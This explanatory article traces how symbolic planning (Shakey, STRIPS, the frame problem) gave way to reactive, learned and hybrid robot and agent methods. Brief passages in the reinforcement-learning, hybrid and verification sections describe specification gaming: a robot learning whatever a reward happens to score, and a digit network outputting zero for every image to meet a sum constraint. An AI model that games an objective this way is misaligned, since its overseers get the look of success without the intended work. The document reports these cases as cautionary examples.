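# Why symbolic, search-based and logic-based AI gave way to learned and hybrid methods in robots and software agents

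## What do symbolic, learned and hybrid mean in AI?

Symbolic artificial intelligence gives a machine written facts and rules, and a program that reasons from them. It was the leading approach in AI research from the mid-1950s until the 1980s. Early robots such as Shakey ran on it, using logical inference to plan a way through a set of rooms. The designers of a learned system write down much less about the task. They adjust the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match recorded examples or earn a high score. Learning now handles most of what hand-written rules once did in robots and in software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer for a user. Many current systems are hybrids, which combine a trained network with a planner, a search procedure or a proof checker.

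### Symbols, states and search

A symbol is a mark that stands for something and that a program can copy, compare and combine with other marks. The expression "in(parcel, office4)" contains three symbols, which stand for a relation, a parcel and a room. A rule links such expressions. One rule for a delivery robot might be that if the robot and a parcel are in the same room, the robot can pick up the parcel.

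*State Spaces*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, defines a state as all the information a program needs to predict what an action will do and to tell whether it has reached the goal. In one of the book's examples, a player moves around a grid one square at a time and has to collect four coins. Each move burns a unit of fuel, and the player can refill to 20 units at a fuel station. The state consists of the player's position, the remaining fuel and whether each coin has been collected. A step to the left is an action. The goal is a test that is true or false for any state, such as whether the player has collected all four coins and is at square (1,1), with any amount of fuel left. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one that passes the test.

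To find a solution, a program can try every action from the current state, then every action from each of the results, and so on. These branching possibilities form the search tree, which grows quickly. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, different sequences of ten moves. But on a ten-by-ten grid the game has only 100 × 21 × 16 = 33,600 states, because many sequences lead to the same state. A program that keeps a list of the states it has already reached saves most of the effort. A symbolic planner is a program that searches this way over descriptions written in symbols.

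The basic method assumes that the agent always knows the correct state and that each action has a single known effect. It also relies on the designer to include every relevant detail in the state. The textbook's delivery robot has a state that doesn't include its battery level or whether a parcel is fragile, so a plan that is correct according to that description can still fail when the robot carries it out.

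### Networks, training and policies

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer of units. A small network might take in the brightness of each pixel in a camera image and output the probability that a door is open. Training sets the weights. For the door network, a training program would run through thousands of labelled pictures, measure the error on each batch and shift every weight slightly to reduce that error. Usually no single weight stands for "door" as a symbol does.

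A policy maps states to actions. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes it as π(u | x), which can be read as the probability of taking action u in state x. A person could write a simple policy by hand, such as "If the door looks open, drive forward; otherwise push." In recent robots, the policy is usually a trained network.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error. At each step the policy picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. In Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the aim is to find the policy π with the largest expected sum of rewards from the initial state s₀:

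V_π(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and E is the average over all random outcomes. A legged robot might earn one point for every ten centimetres of forward movement and lose a hundred for a fall. Someone has to write this scoring rule without specifying how the legs should move, and the robot will learn whatever the rule happens to reward.

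Imitation learning uses recorded demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, adjusts the network to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. For example, a person might steer a robot arm through a hundred pick-ups of a cup, and the network would learn to produce similar motions from similar camera views. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that a slightly misaligned grasp can produce a view that appears in none of the demonstrations, so a low error on the recorded data does not guarantee that the robot will finish the task.

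### The physical symbol system hypothesis and GOFAI

Early researchers had a theory of why manipulating symbols should produce intelligence. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a physical symbol system. Such a machine combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into expressions, and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process the system can carry out. On this account, the word "parcel" in a robot's memory designates a real parcel only if the robot can use the word to fetch the parcel, avoid it or otherwise respond to it.

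Their hypothesis was that physical symbol systems have "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". The claim of necessity is that anything with general intelligence will turn out, when someone analyses it, to be such a system. The claim of sufficiency is that people can organise any large enough system of this kind to show general intelligence. They also proposed the heuristic search hypothesis, which says that symbol systems solve problems by generating and modifying expressions until one passes the goal test. Since time and memory are limited, intelligence lies in choosing well what to try next.

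Newell and Simon presented all this as an empirical claim that could be false. They supported sufficiency with twenty years of programs for puzzles, games, scheduling and other tasks. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology, including studies in which people thought aloud while solving problems and programs then modelled the steps. They also counted the lack of any equally specific rival theory as evidence. This last argument has held up least well, because trained networks have since become that rival.

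Whether a successful network refutes the hypothesis depends on what counts as a symbol. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau argued in 1994 that if the ones and zeros in any computer count, the claim that symbol systems are sufficient for general intelligence becomes trivial, since a general-purpose computer can run any program. The claim has content only if symbols are items with a recognisable meaning, such as "cat" or "mat". Under that stricter definition, a network's weights are not symbols, and a network that acted with general intelligence would be evidence against the claim that symbol systems are necessary.

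The philosopher John Haugeland named this research programme "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, in a 1985 book. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview with Costas Pagondiotis published in 2006, he described GOFAI as the first serious attempt to build the general, flexible intelligence of ordinary people. It combined a large stock of facts with an ability to reason from them. It was "old-fashioned" because many younger scientists were turning to neural networks by the mid-1980s. Haugeland also thought that GOFAI had neglected perception and skilled movement, treating them as mere input and output, because nobody had a serious idea of how to build them. In this strict sense, GOFAI aimed at general intelligence, so a parcel-delivery planner would not qualify. Most people now use the term more loosely, for any AI that reasons by manipulating explicit symbols.

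### Three choices behind "symbolic versus learned"

The contrast between symbolic and learned AI combines three choices that a designer can make separately: whether the representation is explicit, whether the knowledge comes from people or data, and whether the computation happens during training or while the system acts.

A representation is explicit when a person can tell what each part stands for, whether it was written by hand or learned from data. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes concept bottleneck models, which are trained networks whose intermediate outputs correspond to concepts people have named. The network learns from data how to produce these outputs, and a user can inspect and correct them.

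The best-known argument about where an AI system's knowledge should come from is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which holds that methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human understanding of a problem. Sutton counts both search and learning among the methods that exploit computing power. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search and very little learning, and it disappointed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Search usually counts as a symbolic method, so the essay is poor support for the idea that learning simply displaced symbolic methods. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, none of which involves moving a body.

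One of the three choices is when to do most of the computation. A planner does most of it after the task arrives, while a trained policy does most of it beforehand, during training. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) moved computation from play to training. They used Stockfish 16, a search-based chess engine, to score every legal move in positions from ten million games, which would have taken about 8,864 days on a single machine. They then trained a network to predict the scores. During play, the network rates each legal move and picks the best without searching a tree. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament among programs, though, it rated 2299, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data, so training captured much of the value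 of search but did not fully replace it.

Control engineers make a similar trade. Model predictive control (MPC) steers a machine by repeatedly optimising its next moments of motion, using hand-written equations of its dynamics. According to the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a network that imitates such a controller often runs much faster and takes the same time at every step, though only a few applications have reached real hardware.

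The table places five kinds of system on the three axes. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot motions. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model (a network trained on large amounts of text) repeatedly chooses an action, such as calling a software tool, and reads the result. The agent in the table uses a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules.

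| System | Is the representation explicit? | Where does the knowledge come from? | When does most computation happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written planner | Yes | People | While acting |
| Chess engine with a learned evaluation | Board and moves, yes; evaluation, no | People write the rules and search; data train the evaluation | Both |
| RL walking controller | Mostly no | Trial and error, under a reward that people write | Training |
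| VLA | Instruction, yes; the link to motion, no | Demonstrations, often with RL | Training |
| Language-model agent with a proof checker | Formal proof, yes; language model, no | Data for the model; people for the checker's logic | Both |

Some of these entries are less clear-cut than they look. Stockfish 16's evaluation network learned from the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish that used human chess heuristics, as Ruoss and colleagues note, so it acquired human knowledge indirectly through its training data. A VLA still has to run a large network repeatedly as the robot moves, even though the computationally intensive training is over.

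Researchers also disagree about which systems to call "hybrid" or "neuro-symbolic". The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reserves the term for networks joined to symbolic components such as solvers, logical rules or descriptions of states and actions. Henry Kautz's scheme, which *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) summarises, is broader and includes a category for the standard way of processing language with deep networks. By that definition an ordinary chatbot is a hybrid, so the label does little to distinguish one system from another. The narrower definition is more useful for robots and agents, but Kautz's finer categories still help. For example, a chess engine that calls a network to judge positions fits his description of a neural subroutine inside a symbolic problem solver.

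The case for combining symbolic and learned methods is that they have different weaknesses. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes symbolic systems as brittle when information is incomplete and too slow in complex, open-ended settings, and neural networks as able to cope with noisy data but often lacking explicit reasoning. Marra and colleagues report that solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers are already central to the leading language models, both as tools the models use and as a source of training signals.

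Combining a network with rules creates a new problem, because each symbol must have the same meaning in both. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system with a rule to stop for red lights and pedestrians. The network may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, since the car stops either way and training never exposes the confusion. The error matters once engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for people.

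### Robust, lifelike and formally verified

A robust system keeps behaving as intended across a broad range of circumstances. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a review of research priorities in AI safety, includes among these circumstances both unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make the system fail. Robustness is a matter of degree and is always relative to some range of conditions, so a walking robot may cope with gravel but fall on ice.

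Behaviour is lifelike when observers judge that it resembles that of a living creature or a person. Measuring this means asking people, and their answers may have little to do with how often the machine succeeds. For example, a stage robot that trips over a cable could still charm an audience with a rehearsed routine.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets its specification for every input that the proof covers. The specification is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. For a lift, it might be that the doors never open between floors. The proof applies only to the model of the lift, so a broken sensor that the model omits can still open the doors. Checking that the specification is the right one is a separate task, which engineers call validation. Marra and colleagues give an example of an inadequate specification. A network reads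 three images of handwritten digits, and the only requirement in training is that the first two digits add up to the third. The network can meet this requirement without learning to read digits by outputting zero for every image, because 0 + 0 = 0.

Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, but the *Singapore Consensus 2026* concludes that present methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. Engineers can get such assurances for a much simpler machine, even one that neither seems alive nor adapts to new conditions. For example, they might prove that a welding arm never moves outside its cage, but nobody would mistake the arm for a living thing, and it might miss every weld if the parts arrived at a new angle.

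### Timeline

- **1956:** Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw develop list processing.
- **1976:** Newell and Simon publish the physical symbol system hypothesis.
- **1985:** Haugeland coins the term GOFAI.
- **1990:** Rodney Brooks publishes *Elephants Don't Play Chess*.
- **1997:** Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess.
- **2012:** AlexNet wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest.
- **2016:** AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go.
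- **2024:** The company Physical Intelligence introduces π0, a VLA.

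## How did a logic-driven robot plan, and why did the method not scale?

Shakey was the first mobile robot to plan its actions by reasoning from a symbolic description of its surroundings. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on it from 1966 to 1972. It carried a television camera, an optical range-finder to measure distances and touch sensors to detect bumps. A radio link connected it to a large computer, which did the planning. Shakey rolled on two motor-driven wheels and had no arm, so it moved objects by pushing them.

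The team kept Shakey's world simple. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) describes half a dozen rooms that contained only large geometric blocks. The researchers painted the blocks so that the camera could pick out their edges, and dark baseboards marked where the walls met the floor. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher of the same generation, estimates in the paper that Shakey probably travelled less than a kilometre in total.

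### From camera image to logical facts

*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the project's technical reports on the robot's second, more capable version, which the team completed in 1971. The robot's programs shared a model of the world, written as statements in predicate calculus, a form of logic for describing objects and the relations between them. One statement might give the room a box was in, and another a general rule, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once. For the last experiments, the model began with 170 statements about the rooms, doors, walls, boxes and the robot itself, including the tilt of its camera.

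Each of Shakey's vision routines found one specific fact, such as the exact position of a box, rather than interpreting the whole scene. To locate a box, the robot pointed its camera at the box's approximate position and took a picture. The program used the model to calculate where the wall should meet the floor in the picture, and erased everything above that line. It divided the rest into regions of similar brightness and identified the floor by scoring each region on its area, outline, brightness and height in the picture. It then chose the neighbouring regions most likely to be faces of the box, traced the edge where they met the floor and found the corners. From the corners, it calculated the box's position and wrote the coordinates into the model.

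The routine worked only if the robot already knew its position to within about a foot and could see at least two of the box's lower corners. It used the model to interpret the picture, so one error in the model could cause another.

### A STRIPS plan worked by hand

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote Shakey's planner, STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver). It describes each action in three parts. The preconditions are the facts that must be true before the robot can take the action. The delete list contains facts that the action makes false or doubtful, and the add list contains facts that it makes true.

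Nilsson gives the example of fetching a box from the room next door. The robot is in room R1 and the box is in room R2. Door D1 connects the two rooms. The goal is to have a box in R1, and two actions are available:

| Action | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through door d from room a to room b | in(robot, a); connects(d, a, b) | in(robot, a) | in(robot, b) |
| Push box x through door d from room a to room b | in(x, a); in(robot, a); connects(d, a, b) | in(x, a); in(robot, a) | in(x, b); in(robot, b) |

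STRIPS begins with the goal and works backwards:

1. It tries to prove from the model that there is a box in R1. The proof fails, but it would succeed if the model contained "in(box, R1)".
2. It searches the add lists for an action that supplies this fact, and finds the push. The box is in R2, so the push has to go from R2 to R1 through D1.
3. It checks the preconditions of that push. The box is in R2 and the door connects the rooms, but the robot is not in R2. "In(robot, R2)" becomes a new, smaller goal.
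4. It finds that going through a door can supply that fact. The preconditions of going from R1 to R2 through D1 are already true.
5. It applies this action to the model by deleting "in(robot, R1)" and adding "in(robot, R2)".
6. The push is now possible. STRIPS deletes the two facts that put the robot and the box in R2, and adds two that put them in R1.
7. It proves the goal from the new model and returns the plan: go through D1 to R2, then push the box through D1 to R1.

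The robot has not moved yet. STRIPS has changed only its own description of the world, so the plan is only as reliable as that description. Shakey's real actions had more preconditions. To go through a door, for example, the robot had to be next to it, with nothing blocking the door on either side.

STRIPS worked back from the difference between the present situation and the goal, an approach taken from Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver. It used QA3, a theorem prover that Cordell Green had developed at SRI, only to check whether a fact followed from one particular state of the model, and left the choice of actions to the search.

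### Carrying out the plan

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) noted that people often think such tasks need little skill or intelligence, although they can require quite complex strategies for planning and execution. Because a wheel might slip or a box might slide off the robot's push bar, a program called PLANEX supervised each plan and compared it with the updated model of the world after every step.

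For each step, PLANEX had a list of the facts that must be true for the rest of the plan to work. It checked these lists from the end of the plan backwards. In the example, it would first check whether a box was already in R1, in which case the job was done. If not, it would check whether the robot and the box were both in R2 and R2 had a door to R1. If so, the robot could push the box, even if it had reached R2 by accident. Otherwise, PLANEX would check whether the robot could still take the first step. It called STRIPS for a new plan only if every list contained a fact that was not true. It ignored facts that made no difference to the goal, such as which way the robot was facing when it finished.

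Below PLANEX, ready-made routines carried out each action. Most of them were tables of conditions and actions. The program read down the table to the first true condition, carried out the action beside it and usually started again from the top. Kuipers and colleagues print the table for going through a door, which in plain words runs as follows:

| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| The robot is in front of the door and the door is open | Drive through |
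| The robot is near the door and the door is open | Line up with the door |
| The robot is near the door and does not know whether it is open | Take a picture of the door |
| The door is closed | Give up |
| None of these | Drive to a point near the door |

A robot that failed to align itself would try again, because the same condition would still be true. To prevent endless repetition, the program normally allowed each line three attempts before returning control to the routine that had called it.

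One experiment tested all these layers together. The team told Shakey, in typed English, to block a door with a certain box. STRIPS planned a route through two doorways. After the robot set off, the researchers put an extra box in front of the second doorway. A vision routine detected the obstacle, measured it, named it BOX3 and recorded that the door was blocked. STRIPS had stored the plan with variables for rooms and doors, so PLANEX could fill in a different room and send the robot another way without replanning. Nilsson reprints a description of the run the team expected, and adds that they later carried it out and filmed it. The description gives no success rate over repeated trials.

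### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by inferring, in a formal language, that a strategy will achieve its goal. They found that a logical description of an action has to cover what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, a difficulty they called the frame problem.

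Suppose a robot's rules say that painting an object makes it blue and that moving it puts it in the garden. If the robot paints a chair and then moves it, logic alone can't establish that the chair is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving a chair changes its colour. The designer has to add a statement that it doesn't, called a frame axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* puts the number of such axioms at almost M × N for M actions and N properties. With 20 actions and 100 properties, if each action changes five properties, the designer must write 20 × 95 = 1,900 frame axioms.

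Green's planner treated the whole problem as a single theorem to prove. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) objected in *STRIPS* that after every imagined movement of the robot, Green's prover might have to prove again that a box had not moved. In a ten-step plan, that can mean ten extra inferences for one stationary box.

STRIPS avoids this work by assuming, without proof, that any fact an action's lists do not mention stays the same. In the case above, the designer lists about five changes for each action, or 100 in all, and writes no frame axioms.

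The convention works only if the lists are complete. If a robot takes a cup holding a spoon out of a cupboard, the spoon moves too, but the model will still have the spoon in the cupboard unless the designer has provided for this. The SRI team handled some of these side effects by recording which facts depended on which. When a box's coordinates changed, for instance, the program discarded any statement that the box was next to something else. But the team also found that a stored plan for pushing two objects to two places could produce a model with one box in both places if STRIPS filled in the same box twice. They had to add a condition that the two objects were different.

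In *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), Fikes and Nilsson called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed", and said it took many years for anyone to give it a precise logical meaning. Logicians looked for a way to state the general rule that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. For example, a robot should conclude that a chair it moves will keep its colour, but withdraw that conclusion if it learns that the move will put the chair in a pot of paint. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because in classical logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers developed logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn, and the technical problem is now more or less solved, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

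A robot with 170 facts can check all of them after every action, but a robot with as much general knowledge as a person could not. How it could pick out the facts that matter is a broader problem that remains in dispute. The relevant facts depend on the task. When the robot takes out the cup, the relevant result is that the cup is ready to fill if the robot is making tea, or that the shelf is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant, so no fixed boundary can separate the relevant facts from the rest. One reply is that people overlook consequences all the time, and a robot need not do better. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how people find the relevant facts as often as they do.

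### The growth of the search

If a robot has ten possible actions at every step, a twenty-step plan has 10^20 possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would take more than 3,000 years to try them all. Keeping a list of visited states helps less here than in the coin-collecting game, because 100 facts that can each be true or false allow 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30.

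Nilsson and Fikes expected this problem, and rejected the simple method of trying every possible action because the search tree would be too large. STRIPS instead works backwards from the goal and tries only actions that supply a missing fact. In the box example, it never tries going through the door to a third room. It can still choose badly because it picks actions by their add lists and ignores their delete lists. An action that supplies one needed fact may therefore delete another.

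A result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, suggests that no planner will be fast on every problem. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994), Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete, even when every fact is a true-or-false statement without variables. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem, however long it takes. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class.

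Some solvable problems also have extremely long solutions. If a robot can flip 30 switches only in the order of binary counting, going from all off to all on takes 2^30 − 1 steps, over a billion, although the problem's description fits on a page. Bylander found that only very severe restrictions on the actions and goals guarantee that planning is easy.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis was a well-known assumption that 3-SAT, a basic puzzle about making a logical formula true, takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. Bylander's result, which shows how hard planning is relative to other problems in PSPACE, still stands because his proof did not use the hypothesis. The new method for 3-SAT does not give a fast method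 for planning either, since nobody knows how to turn every planning problem into a 3-SAT formula without making the formula enormously larger than the problem.

PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case, so it does not explain why any particular robot fails. STRIPS can easily plan how to fetch a box through a door, but the same program runs into trouble when a designer adds more objects and actions.

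### Turning images into correct symbols

A logical proof carries errors in its premises through to its conclusion. If a vision routine reports an open door as blocked, STRIPS will plan a detour that is logically valid but unnecessary.

The SRI team decided at the start not to do extensive research on vision, because they thought existing methods would be good enough. They found few such methods and had to develop their own. One routine checked whether the robot's path was clear by looking for changes of brightness on the floor. When the researchers first ran it, they were surprised that it mistook the texture of the floor tiles for obstacles at steep camera angles. They could correct for the tiles by ignoring very short edges, but shadows and reflections still caused false alarms. In one of the project's reports, they described their first step towards a general ability to see as "very small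 indeed".

Rodney Brooks's *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991) argued that Shakey worked only because its makers had carefully engineered its surroundings. The walls were uniform and well lit, and there were so few blocks that they seldom hid one another. Brooks made the same criticism of a robot arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that copied a stack of white blocks seen against a black background. Its programs could not have handled a simple curved object. The demonstration still encouraged other researchers to write programs for imaginary worlds of blocks, on the assumption that someone could connect them to the real world later.

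The designer also has to choose the symbols in advance. When Shakey's program detected BOX3, it recorded that the robot could push the box, an assumption the team admitted was perhaps optimistic. The picture didn't show how heavy the box was, and the program could find out only by having the robot push it.

### Uncertain and changing facts

Shakey's record of its own position became less accurate as it travelled, because it estimated the position by counting the steps of its motors and small errors built up. A heading error of five degrees would put it about 1.7 feet off course after a 20-foot roll, nearly the width of the robot. The model therefore stored a probable error with each position, and the program increased the error for the robot's own position after every movement. When that error grew too large, Shakey photographed a door frame or corner whose location was in the model and used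 it to correct its position estimate.

The logic in STRIPS could express that a box was in one of two rooms, but not that it was probably in the first. STRIPS therefore could not compare the risk of a quick route that might be blocked with that of a longer one that was almost certainly clear.

STRIPS also assumed that nothing moved unless the robot moved it, that only one action happened at a time, and that actions took effectively no time. Fikes and Nilsson list all three assumptions as limits of the planner. PLANEX could respond when the model showed a change, but it treated every sensor reading as true. If the camera missed a box, nothing prompted PLANEX to look again. Brooks reports that robots built to sense, model, plan and then act often took one to five minutes, or longer, to complete one cycle. A person walks about 80 metres in a minute, so in a busy corridor the model would be wrong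 before the robot had finished planning.

### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that such difficulties came from a mistaken view of intelligence. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later books, he argued that skill does not consist of following rules. A learner driver may follow a rule about when to change gear, but an experienced driver responds to the road directly, usually without considering alternatives. According to Dreyfus, this ability depends on a background of bodily experience, goals and culture that nobody can fully write down as facts and rules.

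He also argued that rules for picking out what is relevant lead to a regress. A robot with a rule to stop when there is an obstacle in its path also needs a rule for what counts as an obstacle. That second rule depends on the situation, because a sheet of paper on the floor matters to a cleaning robot but may not matter to a delivery robot. The robot then needs a third rule to recognise the situation, and so on.

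Defenders of symbolic AI could reply that the regress stops in practice, because any real job involves a limited number of situations, and could point to programs that already worked. Dreyfus answered that those programs played chess or moved blocks, and that their designers had decided in advance which facts could matter, a description that fits Shakey well.

Dreyfus's argument is weak where it infers what machines can do from how people act, because a machine does not have to solve a problem the way a person does. Chess masters may well rely more on trained intuition than on long calculation, as Dreyfus thought, but programs eventually beat them by searching enormous numbers of moves. Dreyfus lost a game to an early program called Mac Hack. His objection is much stronger for a kitchen or an office than for chess, because no designer can list in advance everything that might matter there.

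### How far better planners answered the problems

Planning researchers mostly answered by improving their programs. One improvement was the heuristic, an estimate that tells a search where to look first. Shakey's team invented the best-known example, the A* algorithm for finding routes. For each point n on a map, it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the length of the route so far and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go, such as the straight-line distance. The program always extends the route with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, A* is certain to find a shortest route, and it usually examines only a small part of the map. Most route-finding programs for maps now use some version of it, according to Kuipers and colleagues, and the Mars rover Curiosity uses a descendant. For an action planner, an estimate good enough to cut ten options to two at each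 step would reduce 10^20 sequences to about a million. Good estimates are harder to find for general planning than for maps, where distance provides an obvious one.

A hierarchical planner also reduces the search by first making a rough plan, such as "get to the clock room, then block the door", and filling in the details later. If it can divide a twenty-step problem into four independent parts of five steps each, it has to consider only 4 × 10^5, or 400,000, sequences. This reduction depends on the parts being independent, and someone has to describe the task at several levels of detail. *High-Level Planning in a Mobile Robot Domain* (Wilkins, 1986) applied a later SRI planner called SIPE to an indoor robot. Most of the paper describes the problems of encoding the robot's world and the extensions that solved them. A successor, SIPE-2, planned production at an Australian brewery, where a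 planner can take its facts from written records and does not need a camera.

Faster computers let an exhaustive search look only a few steps further ahead. Kuipers and colleagues compare a machine available to the project in 1966, which did 250,000 additions a second, with a desktop computer that does about four billion operations a second. With ten options at each step, this 16,000-fold increase in speed adds only about four steps.

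Faster planning did make it easier to replan. Fikes and Nilsson had designed PLANEX to reuse old plans wherever possible because they assumed that making a new one took a lot of computation. A robot that can replan in a fraction of a second can abandon its plan whenever something goes wrong. But it still has to detect the problem, and a new plan based on the same false reading will be no better than the old one.

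These improvements made search practical for many well-described problems, though the worst case is as hard as ever. Together with the STRIPS lists and the newer logics, they reduced the technical frame problem to a minor concern for engineers. The STRIPS action descriptions have lasted better than the program itself, and most modern planners use STRIPS rules or something derived from them. None of these advances gave a robot a reliable way to derive true statements about an ordinary room from camera images. Brooks wrote in 1991 that no mobile robot had yet matched all of Shakey's abilities in a more general setting, such as an office. He proposed dropping the central model of the world and connecting a robot's sensors much more directly to its actions.

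## What did reactive and probabilistic robots change?

Researchers call robots built on Brooks's proposal reactive. Probabilistic robots used a central model again, but recorded how likely each fact was instead of treating it as certain. People designed most of both kinds by hand. Learning from data played a limited but important part in Stanley, the probabilistic robot that won a race across the Mojave desert in 2005.

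### Brooks's case against the central model

*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) rejected the physical symbol system hypothesis in favor of the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world. The designer therefore has to connect the system to the world through sensors and motors, because typed input and output are not enough. Shakey relied on a stored description of the world, whereas Brooks wanted the robot to look again. He argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. The difficulty is sensing the right things often enough.

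Brooks drew support from evolution. Insects appeared about 450 million years ago and humans 2.5 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that moving around and sensing a changing environment is the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once an animal can do this. He also considered the opposite view, that progress sped up because symbols were the key invention, so engineers could start with them. He answered that symbol-based mobile robots performed worse than physically grounded ones. That was a fair comparison of the robots of the time, but the argument from evolution is weak by itself because the time evolution took to produce an ability may have little to do with how hard it is to engineer.

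The title is a reply to people who objected that Brooks's robots could not do certain things. He thought it unfair to say that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying just because it does not play chess.

### Subsumption on the robot Allen

Brooks's subsumption architecture divides a robot's program into layers of behaviour, rather than into stages such as vision, modelling and planning. Each layer links sensors to motors and adds a behaviour that an observer could recognise. The designer builds and tests the lowest layer, then adds another on top without rewriting the first.

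The layers consist of finite-state machines, simple programs that are always in one of a few states and change state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The machines send one another small numbers along fixed "wires". A new layer can block the messages leaving an existing machine, which Brooks called inhibition, or replace the messages entering it with its own, which he called suppression. Either effect lasts for two ticks of the clock, or about 0.08 seconds on most of the robots, so the older layer takes over again almost at once if the new layer stops sending messages.

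Allen, the first of these robots, measured distances with sonar, which times the echoes of sound pulses. Its lowest layer avoided obstacles by treating every echo as a force pushing the robot away. The force fell with the square of the distance, so a box one metre to the left pushed four times as hard as a box two metres to the right, and Allen would move right. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was directly in front of it. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then moved away.

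The next layer made Allen wander. Every ten seconds or so, it chose a random direction and combined it with the push away from nearby obstacles. The result replaced the avoidance layer's direction, so Allen roamed the room but still steered clear of the furniture. The stopping reflex worked as before.

The top layer used the sonar to find distant places and steer Allen toward them. Its heading suppressed the random one, and the program again added the push from obstacles, so a chair could turn Allen off course. Without receiving any message about the detour, the top layer measured how far and in which direction the wheels had carried the robot, and sent a corrected heading.

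Allen's program ran on a separate computer, but Brooks's group soon showed how little computation the method needed. Tom and Jerry were two identical toy cars, each with four infrared sensors that detected only whether something was within a set distance. The three-layer program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates, and every wire carried a single bit. The top layer made the car chase moving objects, while the stopping reflex kept it from hitting them. The car therefore followed its target at a short distance, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

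Brooks and his colleagues designed these behaviours by hand. He noted that the work was unrelated to neural networks, and he listed automatic construction of behaviours among the unsolved problems. In 1991 he reported that one robot, Genghis, a six-legged walker with a network of 57 state machines, had learned to coordinate its leg-lifting behaviours from falling down. Most of the knowledge in a subsumption robot still came from people, who chose its reflexes and wiring instead of writing a list of facts.

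### Where subsumption stalled

Herbert, a more ambitious robot, wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. Its behaviours exchanged no messages. After a laser-based routine had lined the robot up with a can, the arm's behaviours detected that the wheels had stopped and started moving the arm. The hand closed whenever something broke a light beam between its fingers. If a person handed Herbert a can, the arm would therefore pull back as if the robot had found the can itself.

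The roboticist Erann Gat thought Herbert marked the limit of subsumption. In *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), he called the robot very unreliable and found no record of a complete and flawless retrieval. Brooks did report one final run in which Herbert found a can, picked it up and brought it back. He also said the robot's chips worked loose about every 15 minutes, a fault unrelated to subsumption. But Gat could also point out that no subsumption robot had matched Herbert in the years since.

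One cause was interference between layers. Gat quotes Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who experimented with subsumption and found in 1991 that it was not modular enough. Upper layers interfered with the internals of lower ones, so a small change to a low-level behaviour could force the designer to redo the whole controller. The number of pairs of behaviours that might conflict also grows quickly, from three pairs among three behaviours to 105 among fifteen. Brooks himself listed combining more than about a dozen behaviours as an unsolved problem.

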